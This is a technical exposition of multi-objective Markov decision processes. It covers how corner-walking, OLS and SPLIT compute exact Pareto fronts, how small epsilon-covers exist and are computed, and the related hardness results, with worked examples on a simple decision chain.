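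Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts arrivals, either by starting in s or by moving there from some state s′. Conversely, every non-negative solution comes from some stationary policy. The solutions form a polytope, and a policy's value on each objective is the sum of its counts weighted by the expected rewards.

There is one equation per state, so a corner of this polytope has at most as many positive counts as there are states. If the process can start in any state, every state has at least one positive count, so at a corner each state has exactly one. The policy therefore takes a single action in each state, which makes it deterministic. The set of value vectors is a linear image of the polytope, so its corners also come from deterministic policies.

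Each state in the chain has two visit counts that add up to 1, so the possible counts form an N-dimensional cube whose 2^N corners are the deterministic policies. The two objectives map this cube onto a line segment, with two corners at the ends and all the others in between.

### Walking from corner to corner

Li and colleagues use this geometry to compute the exact front of a discounted problem. They prove that policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. If two policies differ in one state, gradually shifting probability from one to the other moves the value vector along a straight line. If they differ in several states, the path is curved for almost all models, so it cannot be an edge of the polytope.

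If the three-decision chain's rewards for the second objective rise by 10%, 20% and 30%, from 1, 2 and 4 to 1.1, 2.4 and 5.2, all eight deterministic policies are still on the deterministic front, but the randomised front now has four corners: (1, 9.7), (2, 8.6), (4, 6.2) and (8, 1). From each corner to the next, the controller switches one more reward to the first objective, starting with the reward for which the second objective loses least per unit the first gains. With N decisions, the altered chain's randomised front has N + 1 corners.

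The algorithm starts by choosing any positive weights and solving one ordinary Markov decision process, which gives a corner on the front. It then repeats these steps for each corner it finds:

1. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in exactly one state, and discard those that others dominate.
2. Compute the convex hull of the remaining value vectors and the current one, and keep the faces that touch the current corner.
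3. Check which of these faces are on the Pareto front, and add their other corners to the queue.

The policies that differ from a corner's policy in only one state are enough to determine the true faces around that corner. A face is on the front if some strictly positive weight vector makes every point on it optimal, which a small linear program can check. The algorithm runs until its queue is empty. It finds the whole front because edges on the front connect all of the front's corners.

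With two objectives, the front is the line through neighbouring corners. With three or more, step 3 is necessary because a list of corners alone does not show which mixtures of them are Pareto-optimal. In a model with four states, three actions and three objectives, Li and colleagues found a corner that was on the front although none of the flat faces around it was, and only an edge connected it to the rest of the front.

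The experiments were small, with three objectives, five or eight states, and five to seven actions. In them, the algorithm found every face of the true front. The comparison method evaluated all deterministic policies and built the convex hull. Its running time rose steeply with the number of actions, as expected, since eight states and seven actions allow almost 5.8 million deterministic policies, whereas each policy has only 48 neighbours.

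Li and colleagues also compared their method with Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) on problems with four objectives. OLS finds corners by repeatedly choosing promising weights and solving an ordinary problem for each. Its running time rose much faster as the models grew, but this advantage for the walk may not extend to large models. The walk needs only one full solution, but at each corner it evaluates a policy for every alternative action in every state. A model with 1,000 states and ten actions would require 9,000 evaluations per corner, and solving the ordinary problem again could be faster unless those evaluations share most of their computation.

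### Exceptions in structured problems

The words "almost always" exclude models with exact coincidences, which are common in models designed by hand. In the original chain, for example, the policies at the two corners differ in all N states, and changing either policy in any one state gives a point partway along the edge between them. A program that explored every policy it found on this edge would visit all 2^N policies.

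In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) found that at two corners of the Deep Sea Treasure front, several policies have exactly the same value vector, and the neighbouring policies differ in more than one state. They argue that walking between corners is computationally prohibitive there because the program has to follow exponentially many combinations of equivalent policies. They used OLS instead, which needs only one policy per corner.

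They also prove a weaker property that holds without exceptions. If two neighbouring policies on the front differ in k states, k one-state changes can turn one into the other without leaving the front. The proof uses a weight vector for which both policies are optimal. Each policy then takes an optimal action in every state, so any policy that copies its action in each state from one of the two is optimal for the same weights. A program may still have to search many equivalent policies to find the right sequence of changes.

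Adding a tiny random amount to each reward would remove the coincidences. The program would then compute the exact front of a slightly different problem, and that front approximates the original one.

Luo and Pappas extend the geometry to long-run average costs by replacing visit counts with the fraction of time the system spends on each action in each state. Neighbouring corners of the polytope of these fractions differ in one state, but converting the fractions to costs can still cause the flattening seen in the chain.

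They also give a formula for reaching any point on such an edge by randomising in a single state. Suppose two policies differ only in state i, which the system occupies 10% of the time under the first policy and 40% under the second. To get halfway between their costs, the controller must choose the first policy's action on 20% of visits to i, because the system takes four times as long to return to i after that choice.

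One example is a sensor that tracks a robot arm over an unreliable channel, with estimation error and transmission rate as the two costs. Each corner of the Pareto front is achieved by a threshold policy, which transmits once a certain time has passed since the last successful update. Neighboring corners differ by one step in the threshold, so an algorithm can compute the whole front without solving any Markov decision processes. This requires knowing in advance that the best policies are threshold policies.

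### A faster search for two objectives

With two objectives, a program can find all the corners of the Pareto front by solving single-objective problems, even if neighbouring policies differ in many states. The SPLIT algorithm of Luo, Li and Pappas (2025), in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, works this way. The altered three-decision chain can illustrate it.

Putting all the weight on one objective and then on the other gives the two ends of the front, (1, 9.7) and (8, 1). SPLIT then solves the problem at the weights for which these two points tie. The solution, (4, 6.2), scores higher than both at those weights, so it is a new corner, and SPLIT searches each side of it separately. The weights at which (1, 9.7) and (4, 6.2) tie give another corner, (2, 8.6). For each of the three remaining pairs of neighbours, solving at the weights where they tie gives nothing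 better than the pair itself, which proves that the segment between them is on the front. SPLIT has solved seven problems to find four corners, and in general it solves 2K − 1 problems to find K corners.

Luo and colleagues tested SPLIT on a sensor that monitors a system with normal and alarm states. Transmitting more often uses more energy but reduces errors at the receiver, and the penalty for an error depends on its urgency and duration. They compared SPLIT with a grid search that finds the best policy for each of 100 transmission budgets across the range. The table shows how many ordinary Markov decision processes each method solved.

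| States of the monitored system | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 58 | 73 | 139 | 146 | 208 | 257 |
| Grid search | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |

SPLIT needed 15 to 67 times fewer solutions than the grid search, which gave only an approximation. But the grid search is a weak baseline because it doesn't exploit the front's straight segments. OLS does, like SPLIT, and would probably have come much closer to SPLIT's performance.

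The results show why a designer might want the whole front. In the eight-state system, keeping the average error cost at 10 or below required transmitting only 2% of the time. A designer who set a budget of 20% and minimised the error within it would have transmitted ten times as often as this target required.

SPLIT is exact in theory, but the tested version stopped splitting an interval when a new solution improved the weighted cost by no more than 0.001. It could therefore miss corners that barely stick out. Raising this threshold would shorten the list further but increase the error.

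### How many corners there can be

OLS, SPLIT and the corner walk take longer when there are more corners. SPLIT's solution counts imply that its test fronts had at most about 130 corners each, so exact enumeration was practical. But the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the model, even with two objectives and no randomness.

The proof uses a road network with n junctions, where every road has two costs, a and b, combined into a single cost a + λb. The route with the lowest combined cost depends on λ. If one route alone has the lowest combined cost over some range of λ, its cost pair is a corner of the set of achievable cost pairs. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) traces the first lower bound to Carstensen, who constructed networks with n^Ω(log n) such routes. As n grows, this number exceeds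 any fixed power of n.

Choosing a route through a network is a deterministic Markov decision process, with junctions as states and roads as actions. Some of the prices in the construction may be negative, but weights on objectives cannot be. Replacing a by a − Mb for a large constant M solves this, since it adds M to every price at which the cheapest route changes and leaves the routes unchanged. All the corners are then on the Pareto front.

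Even planar networks, whose roads meet only at junctions, can have n^Ω(log n) corners. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2018) constructs such networks, refuting Nikolova's conjecture that planar networks have few corners. For shortest paths with two costs, the number of corners cannot be much larger, because Gusfield proved an upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)). With three costs, Gajjar and Radhakrishnan prove a higher upper bound of n^((log n)² + O(log n)).

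The number of changes can grow even faster in general linear programs. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) recounts Murty's result that their optimal solution can change exponentially many times as a single parameter varies. Markov decision processes correspond to a special kind of linear program, so this result alone does not show that their fronts can have exponentially many corners. But the shortest-path networks are enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that lists every corner of every model.

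### What the corners leave out

When policies must be deterministic, the corners can omit most of the front, even if they are few enough to compute. With N = 60, the altered chain has 61 corners, which SPLIT could find with 121 solutions, but the deterministic front has 2^60 points, more than 10^18. Almost half of these points lie between the last two corners, where the first objective's total doubles from 2^59 to 2^60, and optimizing a weighted sum of the objectives finds none of them.

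## Why does a small cover always exist, and how small can it be?

The 60-decision chain has more than 10^18 points on its deterministic front, but at a multiplicative tolerance of 10% a cover needs at most 437 of them. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 2000 that almost any problem with a fixed number of objectives has a cover whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.

### The logarithmic grid

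The proof needs every value to be positive. Let K be the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible value of an objective (the largest such ratio, if the objectives differ), and rescale each objective so that its lowest value is 1. Now mark each axis at 1, 1 + ε, (1 + ε)² and so on, until the marks reach K. This divides the axis into

m = ⌈log K / log(1 + ε)⌉

intervals, where the brackets mean rounding up. Together, the marks on all d axes cut the space of value vectors into m^d cells.

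Two points in the same cell differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε in every objective, so each covers the other. If we keep one front point from each cell that contains any, we cover the whole front with at most m^d points.

We can get a smaller cover by grouping the cells into columns. The cells in a column share the same intervals on the first d − 1 objectives and differ only on the last. From each column that contains any points, we keep one point from the highest occupied cell. On the first d − 1 objectives, this point is within a factor of 1 + ε of every point in the column. On the last objective, it is within the same factor of the points in its own cell and at least as good as those in lower cells. The kept points therefore form an ε-cover of at most m^(d−1) points.

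The three-decision chain at ε = 0.5 has K = 8 and m = 6. Points whose first total is 1, 2, 3 or 8 each have their own column, totals 4 and 5 share a column, and so do 6 and 7. The grid keeps six of the eight points, so it saves little. But with 20 decisions, the values run from 1 to 2^20 and the front has 1,048,576 points. Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 members are enough at ε = 0.1.

The bound is small because it depends on K only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.1, doubling the range of values adds about seven intervals, whatever its size. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis assume only that a polynomial-time program can compute the objectives of any given solution. Such a program can output only polynomially many digits, so log K is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

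The bound is even simpler for many decision processes. If a discounted process never ends and every reward is between r_min > 0 and r_max, every total is between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so K is at most r_max/r_min, regardless of the number of states. With rewards from 1 to 100 and two objectives, 49 policies form a cover at ε = 0.1. The argument doesn't depend on the number of points on the front, so it also holds for infinite fronts, and it holds whether or not policies may randomise.

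The theorem does not hold for a fixed additive tolerance, as Diakonikolas and Yannakakis point out. In the 20-decision chain with an additive tolerance of 1, each point still covers at most three points, so a cover needs at least 349,526 points. Additive covers are small when the tolerance is a fixed fraction of the range. With a tolerance of 1% of the range, the grid has 100 equal intervals per axis, and the column argument gives a cover with at most 100^(d−1) members.

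### How the bound grows with the number of objectives

The table gives m^(d−1) for values between 1 and 2^20, or about a million.

| Objectives | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 146 | 1,394 |
| 3 | 1,225 | 21,316 | 1.9 million |
| 4 | 42,875 | 3.1 million | 2.7 billion |
| 5 | 1.5 million | 454 million | 3.8 trillion |

Some fronts need exponentially many points, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth. One example is the set of all vectors (c^j₁, …, c^j_d), where c is slightly larger than 1 + ε and the exponents are non-negative whole numbers that add up to a fixed J. Because the exponents have the same sum, each vector has a larger exponent than any other vector on at least one objective, and so exceeds it there by at least a factor of c. Since c is larger than 1 + ε, no vector covers another, and every cover must contain them all. This set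 is the deterministic front of a process with a single decision and one action for each vector.

At ε = 0.1, with values up to 2^20, J can be 145. With two objectives there are 146 such vectors, which equals the bound in the table. With three there are 10,731, about half the bound, and with five there are 19.7 million. These are worst cases, and a typical front may need far fewer points. But nobody can guarantee a small cover for five objectives without knowing more about the problem.

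### A proof that nobody can run

The proof selects points from the front cell by cell but doesn't show how to find them. Listing the whole front and then thinning it would take exponential time on the chain. A planner needs a way to check what lies in a cell without listing the whole front, and for some problems no fast way exists unless P = NP.

In one example from Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, the user wants many routes through a network that share no links, and wants the longest of them to be short. Either aim is easy to optimise alone. If k such routes exist within a given length, a fast algorithm can find k/2 that are at most twice that length, which is enough to build a cover at ε = 1. But for some smaller fixed ε, building a cover is NP-hard, although the theorem guarantees that a small one exists. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also identify the gap problem, which an algorithm must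 be able to solve for each cell. Linear programs can solve it for randomised policies.

### The smallest cover for two objectives

A grid cover can be far from the smallest one. Perny and colleagues computed both for a variant of the decision chain whose front has 2^30 points:

| Tolerance ε | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the grid cover | 361 | 194 | 135 | 104 |
| Members of the smallest cover | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

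The grid produced about 25 times as many policies as necessary. Someone could read through only the necessary policies in a short meeting, but the full list would be too long to review.

With two objectives, a greedy method finds a smallest cover. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis describe it for costs, and Perny and colleagues adapt it to rewards. It works along the front from one end to the other:

1. Find the point with the highest first objective. Call it the target.
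2. Among all points whose first objective is at least 1/(1 + ε) of the target's, find the one with the highest second objective. Add it to the cover.
3. Among all points whose second objective is more than 1 + ε times that of the point just added, find the one with the highest first objective. This is the new target. Go back to step 2, or stop if there is no such point.

On the three-decision chain with ε = 0.5, the first target is (8, 1). A point that covers it needs a first total of at least 8/1.5, or about 5.3. Of the points that meet this bound, (6, 3) has the highest second total, so the method adds it. It covers every point with a second total up to 4.5. The next target is (4, 5), which has the highest first total among the points still uncovered. Covering it takes a first total of at least 4/1.5, or about 2.7, and the best choice is (3, 6). This covers every remaining point with a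 second total up to 9, which is all of them, so the method returns (6, 3) and (3, 6).

No cover can be smaller, because no single point covers two targets. Here, any point that covers (8, 1) has a second total of at most 3, so it cannot also cover (4, 5). In general, a point that covers one target has a second objective no higher than that of the point the method added for that target, and all later targets exceed that value by more than the tolerance. So if the method finds q targets, every cover has at least q members, and the method returns exactly q.

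On the 20-decision chain at ε = 0.1, the method returns ten points, compared with the grid's bound of 146. Their first totals are spaced almost evenly, from 953,251 and 857,926 down to 95,325. Each step raises the second total by about 10% of the sum of the two totals, so the smallest cover has about 1/ε members no matter how many decisions the chain has.

The grid does badly here because it uses the same relative precision for small values as for large ones. It puts first totals of 1,000 and 1,200 in different columns, even though the second total is almost a million in both cases. The greedy method's last point, (95,325, 953,252), covers every point with a first total up to 104,857, and these points occupy more than 100 columns of the grid.

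### When the subproblems have only approximate solutions

The optimality proof assumes that the program solves steps 2 and 3 exactly. For randomised policies, each step is a linear program and can be solved exactly, so Perny and colleagues obtain a smallest cover for two objectives in polynomial time. For shortest routes with two costs, these steps are NP-hard, so the program instead finds solutions within a factor of 1 + δ of the best.

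A small error of this kind can make the list much longer. Suppose a single point barely covers the whole front. A solver with an error of one part in a thousand may instead return a neighbour that is one part in a million worse and fails to cover one end. The program cannot determine whether the better point exists, so it has to add a second point to cover that end. If the smallest cover has k points, the greedy method with approximate steps can return as many as 3k − 1.

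Diakonikolas and Yannakakis reduce this to 2k by using two kinds of approximation. The first satisfies the limit on the constrained objective exactly and is slightly suboptimal on the optimised objective. The second may violate the limit slightly, but does at least as well on the optimised objective as any solution that satisfies it. The program alternates between them, so every two points it adds take it at least as far along the front as one point of a smallest cover. It needs at most 4k calls to the solver.

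No fast algorithm can do better in general, unless P = NP. A version of the decision chain shows why. Let the rewards be whole numbers with sum S, and let the final payment to both objectives be S/2. Every value vector's components then sum to 2S, and the ends of the front are (3S/2, S/2) and (S/2, 3S/2). At ε = 0.5, a policy that covers both ends needs at least S on each objective, so its value must be exactly (S, S). Such a policy exists only if the controller can divide the rewards into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so deciding whether one deterministic policy is enough is also NP-hard.

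Diakonikolas and Yannakakis use a similar construction for routes with two objectives to minimize. Two routes always form a cover, and one route is enough only if an equal split exists. A fast algorithm that always returned fewer than twice the minimum number of routes would have to return one route whenever one is enough, so it would solve the partition problem. They also chain many copies of the construction to show that the difficulty remains for larger covers.

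Some problems allow only a still weaker solver, one that may err on both objectives at once. Vassilvitskii and Yannakakis showed that such a solver is enough to find a list of at most 3k points. Bazgan, Jamain and Vanderpooten give a simpler algorithm with the same guarantee in *Approximate Pareto sets of minimal size for multi-objective optimization problems*. They also prove that this guarantee is the best possible for the knapsack problem, which involves packing valuable items into a bag of limited capacity.

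Their proof again uses an equal split. Ordinary items have weights b₁, b₂ and so on, and each is worth its own weight in both objectives. The bag holds half their total weight. There are also two special items, one for each objective. Each fills the bag and is worth 1 + ε times the bag's capacity in its own objective and nothing in the other. If some ordinary items fill the bag exactly, that packing alone covers both special items. If none do, the best packing of ordinary items falls just short of covering either special item, and the smallest cover has three members. With p objectives and p special items, the smallest cover has either one member or p + 1.

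### What exactness costs

If we keep the point with the highest last objective in each column, the column argument gives a cover that is exact on that objective, which protects a user with one hard limit on it. Bökler, Chimani and Jasper (2026) use this form of the argument in *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets for APX-Hard Multiobjective Problems*. They also note that no general method can guarantee a polynomial-sized cover that is exact on two chosen objectives, because the front for two objectives alone can be exponentially large and a cover that is exact on both must contain all of it.

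A cover that is exact on one objective can stay reasonably small, but it may need more members than an ordinary cover. In the three-decision chain at ε = 0.5, a cover that is exact on the second objective needs four members, such as (1, 8), (2, 7), (4, 5) and (7, 2), instead of two. In the 20-decision chain at ε = 0.1, it needs more than 120 instead of ten. Each further decision adds about seven members to the exact cover, while the ordinary cover stays at about ten, so the ratio between their sizes has no upper limit. The grid's bound of 146 is therefore not far above the size needed for exactness.

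*One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily large. *Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that no extra points are needed if the exact objective may differ from one point to the next. Suppose y is on the front and covers x. If y were worse than x on every objective, x would dominate y, and y would not be on the front. So y is at least as good as x on at least one objective, and this holds for any cover made of front points. This doesn't help a user who has a legal limit on one particular objective.

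Some algorithms for two objectives compute a cover that is exact on one objective and has at most twice the minimum number of members, provided the solver can be made as accurate as desired. Bökler and colleagues extend the approach to problems where the solver can only guarantee a fixed factor β on the second objective. Their cover has a tolerance factor of (1 + ε)β on that objective, and its size is at most proportional to log β times the smallest possible. They prove that no method of this kind can achieve a better dependence on β.

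### Three or more objectives

The greedy method needs an order on the front to define "the next uncovered point". With two objectives, this order exists because moving along the front always raises one objective and lowers the other. With three objectives, the front is a surface and has no such order.

Koltun and Papadimitriou, in *Approximately Dominating Representatives*, studied the problem for database queries, where the program already has every point and only has to choose a few. They proved that finding the smallest cover takes polynomial time in two dimensions but is NP-hard in three or more. The problem therefore remains hard in three or more dimensions even when the whole front is known.

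Choosing a small cover from a list of points is a case of the set cover problem. Each point covers some set of points, and the goal is to cover the whole list with as few of these sets as possible. The standard heuristic repeatedly picks the point that covers the most points still uncovered. For n points, it returns at most about log n times the minimum. Koltun and Papadimitriou asked whether it does better on Pareto fronts, since these have more structure than arbitrary sets. Bazgan and colleagues showed that it does not by constructing fronts with three objectives where two points are enough, but the heuristic keeps picking other points because they cover more of the uncovered points at each step. On such a front with about a million points, it returns 19.

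Other algorithms use the geometry better. For three objectives, Koltun and Papadimitriou gave an algorithm whose cover is at most a constant factor larger than the smallest one, and Diakonikolas and Yannakakis showed that the constant can be 25. For d objectives, they obtain a factor proportional to d · log k, where k is the size of the smallest cover. This is better than log n when a few policies cover a very long list. If d can grow with the input, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than log n, unless P = NP.

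A planner usually has no list to start from, so Diakonikolas and Yannakakis work in two stages. The first computes a grid cover with a small tolerance δ, and the second treats that cover as a complete list and shortens it. For each member of the smallest ε-cover, the list has a point that covers it within a factor of 1 + δ, and together these points cover the list within (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The list therefore contains a cover of itself at that tolerance that is no larger than the smallest ε-cover of the front, and the second stage looks for one nearly as small. The shortened list covers the original front within (1 + ε)(1 + δ)². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the final tolerance is 12.2%, and for three objectives the shortened list is at most 25 times as long as the smallest list with a tolerance of 10%.

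Accepting a looser tolerance gives a better guarantee on the cover's size. For three objectives, an algorithm by Vassilvitskii and Yannakakis returns a cover at most four times as large as the smallest ε-cover, for any final tolerance above (1 + ε)² − 1, which is 21% for ε = 0.1. They also proved that an algorithm relying only on a solver that may err on every objective cannot stay within a constant factor of the minimum size without loosening the tolerance.

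For more than three objectives, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis conjectured that a constant factor is possible with a somewhat looser tolerance, where the factor and the tolerance may both depend on d. In 2013 Perny and colleagues described the smallest cover of a multi-objective Markov decision process with more than two objectives as an open problem. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* reported in 2019 that nobody knew whether the more accurate solvers, which improve the factor from 3 to 2 for two objectives, also help with three. The 2026 framework of Bökler and colleagues works for any fixed number of objectives, but they compare the length of its list with the minimum only for two.

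### Fixing the length of the list instead

A committee may prefer to fix the number of policies, say at five, and ask for the smallest tolerance that many can achieve. With two objectives and subproblems solved exactly, a program can find this tolerance by running the greedy method at different tolerances until it finds the smallest one that gives at most five policies. For two policies in the three-decision chain, the smallest tolerance is ε = 1/3, again with (3, 6) and (6, 3). When the solver is only approximate, finding the exact smallest tolerance is NP-hard, but a program can approximate it as closely as desired.

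With three objectives, the guarantees are much weaker. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can stay within any constant multiple of the best factor 1 + ε, even with a complete list of points. They can guarantee only the ninth power of that factor, up to a constant. If the best five policies come within 10% of every achievable point, the ninth power of 1.1 is about 2.4, so the guarantee allows policies with less than half the achievable value on some objective. It is safer to fix the tolerance and accept however many policies result.

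A user who can choose randomly among the listed policies may need an even shorter list, as with the chain's two extreme policies. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis observe in *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves* that for convex fronts, such lists can be arbitrarily smaller than ordinary covers.

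## How is a cover computed when policies may randomise?

When policies may randomise, a program can compute an epsilon-cover for a discounted process in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives, as Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2006. Earlier planners sampled the front, for example by trying various weights, with no guarantee about what they missed. The proof expresses the planning problem as a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) and then applies a general theorem of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis. A second method needs only a solver for ordinary Markov decision processes, and current software uses a version of it for large models.

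### A linear program over visit counts

The variables of the linear program are the discounted visit counts x(s, a), also known as discounted state-action frequencies, which sum to 1/(1 − γ). A policy's value on objective i is the sum of these counts weighted by the expected rewards rᵢ(s, a), so it is linear in the counts. It is generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because changing those probabilities in one state also changes how often the policy visits other states.

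The constraints are that the counts are non-negative and satisfy the balance equations, by which visits to each state equal arrivals there. Chatterjee and colleagues also use these equations to prove that stationary policies suffice. Take any policy π, however much memory it uses, and let n(s) be the sum of its counts x(s, a) over all actions. Let σ be the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/n(s). (If n(s) is zero, any action will do.) The visit counts m(s) of σ satisfy

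m(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} m(s′) P(s′, s)

where P(s′, s) is the probability that σ leads from s′ to s in one step. Because of how we chose σ, the numbers n(s) satisfy the same equations.

The equations have only one solution. If there were two, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γ Σ D(s′) P(s′, s), so the sum of the absolute values |D(s)| would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that sum must be zero. So σ visits every state and takes each action there as often as π does, which gives it the same value on every objective.

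In White's one-state example with γ = 0.9, the policy that alternates between the first two actions has discounted counts of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 for the first and 4.74 for the second. The stationary policy with the same counts takes the first action with probability 0.526 at every step. Both policies have a value of about (15.8, 14.2).

To check whether any policy meets a target vector b, a program adds the constraint Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ bᵢ for each objective. The enlarged system has a solution exactly when such a policy exists, and dividing the counts as above turns the solution into such a policy. The check takes polynomial time because it is a linear program, whereas the same question is NP-hard for stationary deterministic policies.

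### The gap theorem

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that even an approximate version of this check is enough to build a cover. In their gap problem, the input is a target b and a tolerance ε. The solver must do one of two things:

- return a solution worth at least bᵢ on every objective i
- report, correctly, that no solution is worth at least (1 + ε)bᵢ on every objective

If some solution meets b but none reaches the higher level, either answer is acceptable. By the theorem, for a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can construct an ε-cover in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε if and only if an algorithm can solve the gap problem in time polynomial in both.

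To build a cover from a gap solver, choose δ so that (1 + δ)² = 1 + ε, which makes δ about half of ε. Lay a logarithmic grid with ratio 1 + δ over the space of values, starting one step below the lowest value, and solve the gap problem with tolerance δ at every corner. The solutions returned form an ε-cover. To see why, take any vector x on the front, and on each axis let bᵢ be the highest mark with (1 + δ)bᵢ ≤ xᵢ. Since x exceeds the corner b by the factor 1 + δ everywhere, the solver cannot report that nothing does, so it returned some y with yᵢ ≥ bᵢ. The next mark up would have been too high, so

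xᵢ < (1 + δ)² bᵢ = (1 + ε) bᵢ ≤ (1 + ε) yᵢ

and y covers x. The program can then discard any solution that another one dominates.

For the other direction, an algorithm given a target b can compute an ε-cover and search it for a member that meets b. It returns such a member if one exists and otherwise reports that no solution reaches (1 + ε)b. That report is correct because, if some solution did reach (1 + ε)b, the cover would contain a member y with (1 + ε)yᵢ ≥ (1 + ε)bᵢ for every i, and y would meet b.

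The slack between the two levels can make a hard problem manageable. Suppose a planner wants many short routes that share no links, and maximises the number of routes under a strict length limit. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis note that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate this maximum within any constant factor. The gap problem, however, is easy at ε = 1.

### Sweeping the grid

For randomised policies, the linear program checks targets exactly, so it does more than the theorem requires. The grid can then use the full ratio 1 + ε, because any policy that meets the corner just below x already covers x. One objective does not need a grid at all, since the program can maximise it directly. With values rescaled so that the lowest is 1, the algorithm is:

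1. Mark each of the first d − 1 objectives at 1, 1 + ε, (1 + ε)² and so on, up to its highest value.
2. For each combination of marks b₁, …, b_{d−1}, maximise V_d over all non-negative counts that satisfy the balance equations and give Vᵢ ≥ bᵢ for i = 1, …, d − 1. Skip the combination if no counts do.
3. Convert each solution into a stationary policy, and discard the dominated ones.

With two objectives, rewards from 1 to 100 and ε = 0.1, this takes 49 linear programs, whereas the general construction would make 9,409 gap calls. With three objectives, it takes 2,401 linear programs. For d objectives, each program has one variable for each state-action pair and one constraint for each state, plus d − 1 more constraints. The total time is polynomial in the model's size and in 1/ε when d is fixed, but exponential in d. If the marks are spaced ε apart instead of by a ratio of 1 + ε, the same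 procedure gives an additive cover, which also works for zero and negative values.

The three-decision chain shows what a single call does. It needs no discounting because it ends after the third decision, and the controller visits each state once. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of giving the rewards 1, 2 and 4 to the first objective. The first objective's expected total is 1 + p₁ + 2p₂ + 4p₃, and the second's is 9 minus that.

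At ε = 0.5, one corner of the grid is the target (1.5³, 1.5⁴), or about (3.38, 5.06). The program maximises the second total while keeping the first at 3.375 or more. One optimal solution is p₁ = 0.375, p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, which has value (3.375, 5.625) and meets the target. No deterministic policy meets it, because (3, 6) is too low on the first objective and (4, 5) on the second. A gap solver restricted to deterministic policies could correctly report failure, since no policy reaches 1.5 times the target, about (5.06, 7.59).

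The full sweep solves six programs, one for each mark from 1 to 7.59. The six policies it returns cover the whole segment from (1, 8) to (8, 1), although two policies with values (3, 6) and (6, 3) would be enough.

The policy in this example randomises in only one state. Linear programming software usually returns a corner of the set of feasible solutions, and a policy from such a corner uses at most d − 1 actions beyond one for each visited state. It therefore randomises in at most d − 1 states, though it may mix several actions in one state. This limit could matter to an engineer who wants behaviour to be as predictable as possible.

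Perny and colleagues timed a sweep on random models with 50 states, five actions and three objectives. Computing a cover of the Pareto front and then extracting the fairest policies took an average of 102 seconds at ε = 0.2 and 266 seconds at ε = 0.05, with most of the time spent on the cover. These models are small, so the polynomial bound does not make the method fast in practice. A sweep can save time by skipping any corner that the previous solution already meets, as Perny and colleagues do when they search for fair policies directly.

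### Solving ordinary problems for a list of weights

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also give a method that doesn't constrain any objective. For d objectives, let M be 4d²/ε, rounded up. For each vector of whole-number weights between 0 and M, the method finds a policy that is optimal for the weighted sum of the objectives. These policies may not be a cover by themselves, but mixtures of them cover the front.

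The proof starts with balanced vectors, in which no objective is more than twice any other. Suppose a balanced vector x on the front is not optimal for any weights on the list. The weights for which x is at least as good as every policy found form a cone, which must be narrow because it contains none of the listed weights. The value vectors that determine the cone's sides then lie almost in a plane around x, and some mixture of them is close to x. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis calculate that this mixture differs from x by a relative error of at most 4d²/M on each objective, which is at most ε.

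Unbalanced vectors need larger weights. If the first total is 100 times the second, multiplying the second by 64 brings the two within a factor of 2, and a weight of w on the rescaled objective is the same as a weight of 64w on the original. Large weights can be further apart, because only their relative precision matters. The program therefore tries every whole number up to M, then even numbers up to 2M, multiples of four up to 4M, and so on, until the weights can offset the largest possible imbalance. Each doubling adds only about M/2 values per objective.

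The list is too long to use in practice. At ε = 0.1, M is 160 for two objectives, which gives about 26,000 weight vectors before any doubling. For three objectives, M is 360, which gives about 47 million. Many of these vectors are redundant because they are multiples of one another, but the rest would still take far more work than the grid of linear programs.

The method shows that having several objectives adds little theoretical difficulty when solutions can be mixed. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that, for such problems with linear objectives, a fast algorithm for computing covers exists exactly when a fast algorithm can approximate the single-objective problem as closely as desired.

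### Why near-optimality for every weight is enough

One can prove with von Neumann's minimax theorem that mixtures of policies that do well on weighted sums form a cover. Under the theorem, neither player in a zero-sum game gains by moving second if both may randomise.

Let y¹, …, yᵐ be the value vectors of the policies on a list. Suppose that for every weight vector w, with non-negative components that add up to 1, some policy on the list is within ε of optimal. Now fix any achievable vector x. Imagine a game in which one player picks a policy j from the list, the other picks an objective i, and the first player wins yʲᵢ − xᵢ. A lottery q over policies is a mixture with value z = q₁y¹ + … + qₘyᵐ, and a lottery over objectives is a weight vector w. The minimax theorem then gives

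max over q of minᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) = min over w of maxⱼ w · (yʲ − x) ≥ −ε

The inequality holds because, for each w, some yʲ satisfies w · yʲ ≥ w · x − ε. The best lottery on the left therefore has zᵢ + ε ≥ xᵢ for every objective i, so its mixture covers x. Together, the mixtures form an additive ε-cover.

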